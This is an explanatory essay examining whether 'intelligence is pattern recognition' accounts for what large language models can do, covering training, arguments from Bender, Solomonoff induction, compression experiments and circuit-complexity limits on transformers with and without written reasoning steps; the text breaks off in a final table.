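# Does "intelligence is pattern recognition" explain what large AI models can and cannot do?

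## What it means to call intelligence pattern recognition

Pattern recognition means matching a new input to regularities learned from earlier examples. It is how people pick out a friend's face in a crowd and how spam filters sort mail. To say that intelligence is pattern recognition is to claim that all thought works this way, including reasoning, planning and the use of language. Psychologists and philosophers debated this claim long before computers could hold a conversation.

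Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have revived the argument. Engineers build them mainly by training them to predict text, and many people describe the result as pattern recognition on a huge scale. Some of these people conclude that the models must run into firm limits. Others conclude that pattern recognition, carried far enough, is most of what intelligence is. A third group argues that neither conclusion follows, because the label describes how engineers train the models, not what the models have learned. Choosing between these views requires knowing how language models are made and stating the claim in a form that could turn out false.

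### How a language model learns

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds them up, transforms the total and passes it on. In the transformer, the dominant design, a mechanism called attention also lets the network use the numbers for some tokens to update those for another, so the numbers for "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

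Training compares those probabilities with text that people wrote, in which "To be or not to" is followed by "be". The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of only about 0.1. For every weight, an algorithm works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and adjusts the weight in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The network ends up with whatever weights produced good predictions, without anyone entering rules of grammar or dates of birth by hand.

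This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine." Developers then turn it into a chatbot through post-training. They train it on chosen pairs of requests and good replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect what people prefer or, for a math problem, whether the final answer is correct.

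A model writes one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again on the longer text. Developers train reasoning models, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a chain of thought before answering. This is intermediate text that the model can read back as it writes the rest.

### Who makes the claim, and what they take it to show

The limiting reading holds that models only match patterns and therefore cannot do certain things. Its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how the forms tend to combine and with no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that the stitching follows probabilities. The paper argues that the text used for training is only form, while meaning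 depends on something outside the text, including the intentions of people who write to one another. It concludes that if the output seems coherent, the reader has supplied the coherence. Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew (2021) that the technology is at base "about pattern recognition" and that the patterns come from the training data. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), she disowns the looser slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot" and applies the phrase to language models used to synthesise text.

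In their 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried that a model might handle form "well enough to cheat its way through tests" of understanding. They did not predict low scores, so a high score does not by itself refute them. Other critics predict failure more directly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued that language models lack models of the world, and that more text improves their matching of word sequences without giving them such models. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls what language models do approximate retrieval, meaning that they produce an answer by loosely recombining remembered examples. Such retrieval should work when a similar example is in memory and mislead otherwise. He extends this doubt to chains of thought.

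The affirming reading accepts the description but drops the "only". Howard Margolis, a social scientist, defended a pattern-based theory of human judgement in a 1987 book. Egil Diau (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Rethinking Intelligence* that language, planning, causal reasoning and reading other people all reduce to matching against stored experience. As evidence, he points to common errors, such as judging a stranger by a stereotype, which look like matches on surface resemblance. He also points to expert insight, which looks like the same process working well, as when a chess master recognises a position instead of calculating through it.

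Lupyan, a psychologist, and Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, make a more modest claim in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026). They show that models can recover much of the sense of passages whose content words are nonsense, and they call pattern matching "a key ingredient" of intelligence, though not necessarily the only one. They credit a good part of human mathematics and science to aids such as numerals, diagrams and language itself, which let a pattern-matching mind work with larger and more abstract patterns than it could manage alone.

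### The training goal and the trained model

Both critics and enthusiasts tend to infer how a model works from how it was trained. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because pretraining minimises the error in predicting tokens. They object that this ignores post-training, which adjusts the same weights towards other goals, and that it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of the system. People who affirm that intelligence is pattern recognition can make the same mistake. Diau writes that modern models, including DeepSeek-R1, reached their abilities through next-token prediction alone, but DeepSeek-R1's developers used reinforcement learning.

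The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a network trained for prediction need not contain anything that looks like a guess about word frequencies. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, he points out, yet a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction. He cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This task is literally next-token prediction, and the researchers found that Claude does it with a geometrical method that tracks position in the line and compares it with the line's length.

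The comparison works as a rebuttal. Selection can favour a mechanism that looks nothing like the criterion for selection, and one clear case is enough to show that the inference is invalid. Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off, because it matches processes at different levels. Evolution corresponds to the company that designs the model, and next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a single brain. For this closer parallel he relies on predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by predicting their next sensory input and correcting the error, so the parallel is only as sound as that theory.

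Evolution and pretraining also differ in how much they can store, which matters more for the present question. Alexander notes that the genome is too small to hold most of what a person needs to know, which is why evolution produced learners. Pretraining is much less constrained because it directly sets billions of weights, which have room for a fair amount of the training text. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, although their capacity to do so is limited. Pretraining might therefore give a model arithmetic by storing the answers, at least for sums that appear often, whereas evolution could hardly have done this for people. The comparison with evolution shows that a trained predictor could contain real procedures, but not whether any particular one does.

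### Versions of the claim that could turn out false

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of computational step, which helps clarify what is in dispute. A step is content-specific if it gives suitable results only because of the particular contents at its input and output. A network that labels pictures has learned to link one region of possible images with "train" and another with "cherry", and the first link gives no information about the second. Recalling that "Paris" follows "capital of France" is also content-specific. A content-independent step (Shea writes "non-content-specific") works the same way whatever the contents are. An example is the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies", which would work equally well with trout and swimming.

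The answer depends on the level at which one describes the network. Shea points out that every network follows uniform mathematical rules at the level of weights and sums, as does the chip it runs on. He asks about the level at which patterns of activity in the network represent things in the task. In 2021 he judged that a basic trained network works mostly by content-specific steps at that level, but he allowed that networks could learn steps that are not content-specific. On his account, human concepts take part in both kinds.

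Shea's distinction is about mechanisms, while a related one, between interpolation and extrapolation, is about test questions. Interpolation means answering cases that the training examples cover well, and extrapolation means answering cases outside that coverage. The sophisticated sceptic described by Millière and Buckner grants that models interpolate very well but denies that they extrapolate reliably. This claim depends on what counts as covered, since two questions can have similar wording but different structures, or the same structure in different words.

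In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined the purest case of a content-specific system. A large team of programmers goes through every conversation that two people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number, and stores those in which the second party talks sense. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the questioner replies, it searches again with the longer exchange. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not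 its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

No language model is literally such a machine, because models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Block's example still helps show the limits of storage. His table is complete, so it can answer any question, but a real table would have gaps. Shea notes that a table needs a line for every possible input, and that the number of lines grows exponentially with input length. Covering all pairs of two-digit numbers takes 8,100 lines, and covering all pairs of twenty-digit numbers takes about 8 × 10³⁹. Any system that works by storage must therefore leave out almost all possible inputs, and testing it on those inputs can reveal that it relies on stored answers.

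### Three ways to add

Suppose that three systems have each learned from 8,000 of the 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers, and that each now gets all 8,000 right.

One is a stored table. Faced with a pair it does not contain, it returns the answer for the nearest pair that it does.

Another uses rules of thumb. It has memorised the sum of each pair of tens and the final digit that each pair of units produces. It also estimates the sum of the units by counting any digit from 0 to 4 as 2 and any digit from 5 to 9 as 7. For 47 + 36, the tens give 70 and the units about 14, so the answer is near 84. Since 7 and 6 produce a final digit of 3, the answer is the nearest number ending in 3, which is 83. The estimate is never off by more than 4, and numbers with the same final digit are 10 apart, so combining these rules gets every two-digit sum right.

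The remaining system adds 7 and 6, writes 3, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. It also needs memory for the sums of single digits, but it applies the same step to every column.

On familiar sums no examiner could tell them apart. New sums separate them:

| Sum | Stored table | Rules of thumb | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 36, seen in training | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 47 + 36, one of 100 scattered gaps | 82 or 84 | 83 | 83 |
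| 44 + 47, when training had no sum of two numbers in the forties | 94 | no estimate | 91 |
| 447 + 336 | 198 | 743 | 783 |
| 47 + 36 in base eight | 83 | 83 | 105, after one change |

When the missing sums are scattered, only the table fails, because the remaining examples contain every part the rules of thumb need. Leaving out every sum of two numbers in the forties also removes exactly 100 pairs, but it is a harder test because the remaining examples no longer include 40 + 40, which the rules of thumb need. The carrying system can still answer, since it has learned 4 + 4 in the units column and handles every column the same way. Removing the same amount of data can therefore create very different tests, so knowing only that a model "never saw" a question tells us little about how hard a test that question is.

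Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit can fail on longer numbers. Suppose the method adds two three-digit numbers that end in 47 and 36 and whose hundreds total 700. It adds the hundreds exactly but treats 47 and 36 as "low" remainders worth about 20 each, so its estimate is near 740. The nearest number ending in 3 is 743, whereas the correct sum is 783. The answer is about the right size and has the right last digit, but the tens digit is wrong, and that error is a clue to the method. A table of two-digit sums does worse, because its nearest entry is 99 + 99.

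The change of base is harder to interpret. In base eight, a column carries when it reaches eight, so 47 + 36 is 105. The table's stored answer, 83, isn't a valid numeral in base eight, which has no digit 8. But a carrying system with ten built into it would also fail, so failure in an unfamiliar base may show only that a procedure is narrower than it could be. Changing one number would fix the carrying system, while the table would need a new entry for every sum in which a column reaches eight.

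Scores on long sums can mislead too. A system that carries correctly but makes a mistake in one column out of a hundred will get about 82 per cent of twenty-column sums right, and about 37 per cent of hundred-column ones. Its falling score could be mistaken for that of a system that only looks up answers in a table. Millière and Buckner draw a general lesson from cognitive science, that performance is fallible evidence of competence. A model can be right because the question was in its training data, and wrong for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. They recommend using new, carefully controlled questions and examining the model's internal mechanism.

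### When everything counts as a pattern

If carrying also counts as pattern recognition, the pattern-recognition account cannot predict whether a system will answer 447 + 336 with 198, 743 or 783. A defender of the account could describe carrying this way, since the system recognises a column that has reached ten and applies the response it learned for such columns. Diau makes this kind of move when he writes that apparent logic and planning can often be reinterpreted as "higher-order pattern alignment". He may be right, but then the table, the patchwork and the carrying procedure all count as pattern alignment, so the account fits all three answers equally well and explains none of them.

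Critics of the models have the same problem. A critic who calls each new success a more elaborate kind of matching can still say that models "only" match patterns, but has given up the interesting part of the claim, a prediction of what models cannot do. It would be equally empty to say that all models follow general rules because every network runs on uniform arithmetic at the level of the chip.

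Some of these accounts rule out more than others. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas do not count a calculator as a pattern matcher, because its method of adding is "blind to the values being added". Shea draws a similar line. Diau makes some predictions that can be tested. He expects errors to follow surface resemblance, and people to lose track of reasoning nested more than a few levels deep unless they write it down. The prediction about errors is a better test of his view, because limited working memory would cause the trouble with nesting whether or not thought was pattern matching.

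In Shea's terms, the pattern-recognition account of language models is the claim that their success rests mainly on content-specific computation. It predicts that accuracy will fall as questions move away from the training examples, and that wrong answers will tend to resemble right answers to similar, familiar questions. On the limiting reading, more text and more training enlarge the familiar region without changing what happens beyond it. Opponents on the affirming side can accept the fall in accuracy but dispute how much it matters, because people show it too and because sufficiently abstract patterns, with the help of notation and language, extend far beyond familiar cases. The account may also fit some of a model's abilities better than others. The same network may carry digits in arithmetic and recall facts in geography, or do both within a single answer.

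## The mathematical case that good prediction requires general ability

People write about almost everything, so predicting their text perfectly would require knowledge of almost everything. Some researchers conclude that predicting only the next token does not limit what a model can do. They rely partly on mathematics about an ideal predictor and partly on an informal argument about what predicting particular passages requires. The hard step is showing that either argument applies to an actual trained network.

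### From prediction to compression

The loss that pretraining reduces also measures how compactly text can be encoded using the model's predictions. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token, −log₂ p(next token), is the number of bits an efficient code needs to record it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than −log₂ p gives when p is the true probability.

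Arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "The cat sat" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the half that belongs to "The". The sender then divides that half among the possible second tokens, keeps the quarter of it that belongs to "cat", and does the same for "sat". This leaves an interval 1/64 wide, and it takes about 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits to name a number inside it. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions, checks each time which piece contains the number, and recovers the text. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would leave a wider interval, 1/8, and the message would take about three bits.

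Rounding adds less than two bits in total, however long the message is. Lowering the loss is therefore the same task as shrinking the compressed text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out. This alone does not connect compression with intelligence, since the ordinary file compressor gzip, which mostly exploits repeated strings, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about a third of its size. The interesting question is what the best possible compression would require.

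### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would learn any regularity that a computer program can express. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible program. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a text x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives to x, and the sum runs over all programs.

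Suppose the average includes only two programs. A 10-bit program predicts nothing but zeros, and a 20-bit program predicts zeros with a one in every hundredth place. The shorter program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Both fit the first 99 digits, all zeros, so the ratio stays the same. If the next digit is a one, the shorter program's weight falls to zero and the average follows the longer program from then on. This one-time error adds about ten bits to the average's total loss.

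The same reasoning limits the total cost. The sum S(x) contains the term 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x), and no other term is negative, so

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

Over a text of any length, the universal predictor loses at most ℓ(q) bits more than program q does. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states a related bound on prediction errors. If a k-bit program generates an endless sequence of binary digits, the probabilities that the predictor gives to the wrong next digit add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693 plus the constant over the whole infinite sequence, so the probability given to the wrong digit must approach zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains a similar bound for random sources, which limits the gap between predicted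 and true probabilities. Given tosses of a fair coin, the predictor learns that heads has a probability of 1/2 but not how the next toss will land.

Mathematics gives the best support for the view that intelligence is pattern recognition. Solomonoff's predictor only weighs hypotheses by how well they fit past data, yet it would learn to add numbers of any length, because its hypotheses include programs that carry digits. But "pattern" here means any regularity that a program can express, including procedures that work the same way whatever the content. The theorem gives no reason to think that matching specific content would be enough.

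### Why no computer can run it

Some programs run forever without producing a next digit, and no general method can identify all of them. This is the halting problem, which prevents any computer from completing Solomonoff's sum. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), the problem also rules out good approximations.

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can write a program that repeatedly runs it and outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor. Legg deduces that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity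 must be about that complex itself. Adding the program to the predictor's hypotheses doesn't help, because the same construction defeats the enlarged predictor.

Legg's theorem removes the guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a language model will fail at any task people care about, because nobody writes web pages to contradict a particular model. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) recounts that Solomonoff showed any predictor satisfying his error bound must be incomputable, so no trained network can satisfy it.

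*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that even a close approximation to the ideal mixture can predict much less accurately than the mixture itself. The ideal mixture's total error on a given source of data grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of that source. For an approximation, the extra error can grow in proportion to 1/w. Reducing the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the logarithm, but in the worst case it multiplies the extra error by a thousand. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unusual material, which has little prior weight and is where the limiting reading predicts that models will fail.

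Experiments therefore have to test how closely transformers resemble the ideal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarises work in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the output of randomly chosen programs and found that transformers predicted it best. Transformers did worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths, which later work traced to how they encoded each symbol's position. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Wan and Mei that models gain more from further training on examples they had predicted badly, as a Solomonoff-style learner would. This is weaker evidence, because almost any learner has more to gain where its errors are larger.

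### Predicting more than the author knew

A popular argument is that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. The informal case that good prediction requires general ability is mainly a reply to this.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). A detective novel has a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the reader must predict the next word, which is the name. Sutskever argued that more accurate prediction takes more understanding of the story. In NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), a report on the same conversation, he describes what a network learns as "some representation of the process that produced the text".

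In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, AI researcher Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor sees the product first and must factor it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. A predictor must also anticipate results in scientific papers that the researchers obtained by measurement. Other passages took hours to revise, but the model must predict each word in a single forward pass. Predicting exactly which mistake someone will make can also take more skill than making it. Yudkowsky concludes that no law guarantees that "a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the generator".

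*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 essay, gives a less exotic example and credits Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with the idea. Doctors record what happens to each patient with a new disease, without understanding the disease. To predict the next line of their notes reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

These examples rebut the claim that human ability sets a ceiling, because the training goal keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the training text. They don't establish that any model will improve that far. In the discussion under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one critic objected that the argument doesn't show that existing architectures, with realistic amounts of data, can ever predict so well. Another noted that predicting the signals reaching a human retina is also an unlimitedly difficult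 task, and that we can infer little from this about how clever people are. Yudkowsky replied that he had been rebutting the claim of a ceiling, and did not mean that the model's task is harder in principle than the tasks people evolved to solve.

A model can also improve its prediction of the culprit's name in the detective novel without reasoning from the clues. If it treats six suspects as equally likely, its loss on the name is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. A model that has learned how often the helpful friend turns out to be guilty might give the right name a probability of 40 per cent, which reduces the loss to 1.3 bits. If the novel is famous, the model may have memorized the ending.

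Predicting text well is also different from stating the truth. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that somehow knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. An ideal predictor of today's web would still continue "The solution to alignment is:" with the sort of thing people write there, because the real answer would be a very unlikely continuation. The essay adds that many accounts of the world may fit the same text equally well, and that a learner that cannot run experiments may have no way to choose between them.

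### What compression experiments found

Delétang and colleagues tested the link between compression and generality. They used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors and gave them a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla 70B, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, reduced the images to 43.4 per cent of their size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced them to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent. Stored English phrases would not explain these results, and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it must have picked up much of the structure of each piece from the earlier part of that piece.

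The small models in the same study behaved differently. Delétang and colleagues trained these transformers only on Wikipedia:

| Model | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 weights | 21.7% | 185.1% | 131.1% |
| 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |

The larger model predicted text better but everything else worse, and the images it compressed took up more than twice their original space. Better prediction of one kind of data does not automatically bring wider ability. Size and varied training data probably both matter, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

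These percentages leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, compresses the Wikipedia text to 8.9 per cent of its original size, but including the weights raises the figure to 1,408.9 per cent. The weights should be counted because Solomonoff's bound includes the length of the program. The total is smaller if sender and receiver both train the same network from scratch as the text arrives and share only the training script. The network's poor predictions early in training then add to the length of the compressed text.

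Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared models and reported a nearly linear relation between how well they compress outside text and how well they score on tests of ability. For the models of that time, this is strong support for the affirming side. But it is a correlation, and developers had been making models larger and training them on more and better data, which could improve both measures at once. The result therefore does not show that every way of lowering the loss adds the same ability.

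### What a limited learner can extract

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing time, which real learners lack. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a time limit into the theory. Among all programs that run within the limit, they pick the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner can extract in that time. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that learner. A file of random passwords has many of these random-looking bits and almost no epiplexity.

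Their experiments make the detective argument testable. In one, a simple program generates a sequence from a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another. The model sees the sequence but only part of the table. To predict well, it must use the rows it has and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The trained transformer reached the loss that theory predicts for a system doing both. The generating program never estimates anything, so the model had learned a procedure that the program did not contain.

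In another experiment, models had to predict the state of a row of cells many steps ahead, where the cells switch on and off by a fixed local rule. Models that had to answer directly seem to have learned a growing catalogue of the moving shapes the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Models that could write out the intermediate states did worse at first, but past a certain amount of computing power they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. The same prediction task could therefore be solved with either a catalogue of patterns or an exact procedure, and the amount of available computation influenced which one the models learned.

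Finzi and colleagues also trained models on the same chess games written in two orders. Loss was higher when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them, because the position follows from the moves. Yet after some further training on new tasks, the models given the position first matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better. Lower loss therefore does not guarantee more useful knowledge, and the researchers stress that high epiplexity does not either, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to the next task.

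### What a low average loss can hide

The loss that pretraining minimizes is an average over tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose a 1,000-token article contains one sum, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 10. Raising that probability to 1 would reduce the article's total loss by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Matching the article's style slightly better, so that the loss on every token falls by 0.01 bit, would reduce the total by 10 bits. The small improvement in style therefore lowers the loss about three times as much as getting the sum right.

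A defender can correctly reply that the savings add up across the training text. If one token in every thousand depended on a sum like this, a trillion tokens would contain a billion of them, and answering them all correctly would save 3.3 billion bits. A short program for addition would take up far fewer bits than it saved, so an ideal compressor would learn both the style and the sums. This explains why prediction could produce real procedures. The reply is weaker for skills that the training text seldom requires, and it assumes that training finds the short program.

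The usual loss does not ensure that, because the stored table, the rules of thumb and the carrying procedure all have the same loss on their 8,000 training sums. Solomonoff's weights would separate them by length. A table of all 8,100 two-digit sums takes around 60,000 bits, while a carrying program takes a few thousand at most. But pretraining penalizes a network's errors on the text, not the length of the procedure it uses. Some other feature of training may favour short procedures, though that would need separate evidence.

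Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that even the ideal predictor has difficulty when particular tokens are singled out. They imagine a stream of films, each followed by a label for colour or black and white. The rule for the labels is simple, but the standard bound on prediction error also covers the films, which are enormously complex. When a computable pattern fixes certain digits, the predictor's errors on them shrink towards zero, but for some patterns their sum grows without limit, although very slowly. For labels that follow a quickly computable rule, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better bound on the sum of the squared errors, which depends on the length of the rule and not on the complexity of the films. The ideal predictor will therefore find a simple rule buried in complicated material, though this proof, too, is about a predictor that nobody can build.

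Scaling laws, the most successful forecasts in the field, have the same blind spot. Researchers found that the loss of a model with N weights, trained on D tokens, closely follows

L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β),

where E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data become, and the other constants depend on the kind of data. If α is 0.3, ten times as many weights halve the middle term. Developers can fit the curve on small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. But the formula has no term for addition or for detective work. Two models can both average 2 bits per token while one has saved 3.3 bits on the sum in each article and the other has saved 0.0033 bits on every token. Forecasting a skill requires a further link from loss to that skill.

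The theory therefore implies that training a model to predict human text does not by itself limit it to matching that text or to the abilities of the people who wrote it. But the theory does not imply that a network with a low loss must contain general procedures. Even small, early language models were better than people at guessing the next token of ordinary web text, yet they could barely keep to a subject for a page. A trained predictor's abilities depend on which procedures training finds, and on which of them fit into the computation a transformer performs before producing each token.

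## What a model can compute at once and what it can compute by writing out steps

A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. Mathematicians can therefore prove limits on what it can compute in a single forward pass, and these limits hold for every setting of the weights, and so for every way of training the model. The limits are much looser for a model that writes out intermediate steps.

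### One pass as a shallow circuit

Computer scientists state such limits in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, which lets it count. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

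In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass stays within TC⁰. Attention computes weighted averages over the tokens, and a threshold circuit can add any number of terms in a fixed number of steps. The rest of a layer also takes a fixed number of steps, so each layer adds a fixed amount of depth. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The proof assumes that the number of digits in each of the network's values grows only logarithmically with the text's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

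Long addition is in TC⁰, even though a carry can travel the whole length of a number. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to at least nine. A circuit can check that condition for all the columns at once, so no theorem prevents a model from adding long numbers exactly in a single pass.

### Five cups and a long list of swaps

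Some simple procedures seem hard to handle this way. One example is working out the final order of five cups, which start in a row as ABCDE, after a list of instructions such as "swap places 1 and 2". Counting how often each swap occurs is not enough, because the result also depends on the sequence of the swaps. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same two swaps in reverse give CABDE.

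A person would update the current order after each swap, which takes 1,024 steps for 1,024 swaps. Many people working together can do it faster. One person combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, another combines the next two, and so on, leaving 512 rearrangements. A second round leaves 256, and after ten rounds there is one. Doubling the list adds only one round, but a network with a fixed number of layers cannot add rounds as the list grows.

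The model could try to combine more swaps in each round. To finish 1,024 swaps in two rounds, each worker in the first round would have to combine 32 swaps at once. Five cups allow ten possible swaps, so a table of every 32-swap sequence would have 10³² lines. Like Block's stored conversations, such a table can be described but is too large for anything to hold.

Most complexity theorists think no cleverer shallow circuit can avoid the table, but nobody has proved it. The class NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts Barrington's 1989 proof that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Restricting the instructions to swaps makes the problem no easier, because four swaps are enough to produce any rearrangement.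 If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer can track the cups through lists of every length in one pass, but this argument would not rule it out if the two classes are equal.

### What the results of autumn 2026 left open

AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One shows that random choices add no power to algorithms with very little memory, but none answers this question.

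On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about circuits that only add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. The result does not carry over to ordinary circuits, and he sees no technique in it for separating the traditional complexity classes.

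In the same season, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. This is a reason for caution about other unproved conjectures, including that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Wide agreement that they differ is good evidence, but not a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96.

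If a network computes with the same number of digits however long the text is, its circuits are even weaker. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves limits on such models without relying on an unproven conjecture, and these limits hold even when the models can write a few intermediate steps.

### What written steps add

The cup problem becomes simpler if the model writes the current order after every swap. To produce the next order, a forward pass has to find the last order written, find the next swap on the list, and combine them. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 lines covers every case, however long the list is.

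Each of those 1,200 lines could be a content-specific step in Shea's sense, a memorised link from one particular pair to one particular result. Together, the lines would still carry out an exact procedure on lists that nobody had written before. So a model that produces each token by matching a stored pattern may still be able to carry out long procedures, provided it can write out the steps and the matching is reliable.

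Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the steps add. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps on an input of length n, and TIME(t) for those that a standard model of a computer, the Turing machine, can solve in about t steps. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. The left side says that a transformer can imitate any machine at a cost of one written step per machine step. The right side says that it cannot get much further than that, because a machine can imitate the transformer in turn. The number of steps then decides what is possible:

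| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed number of remembered states, including the cups |
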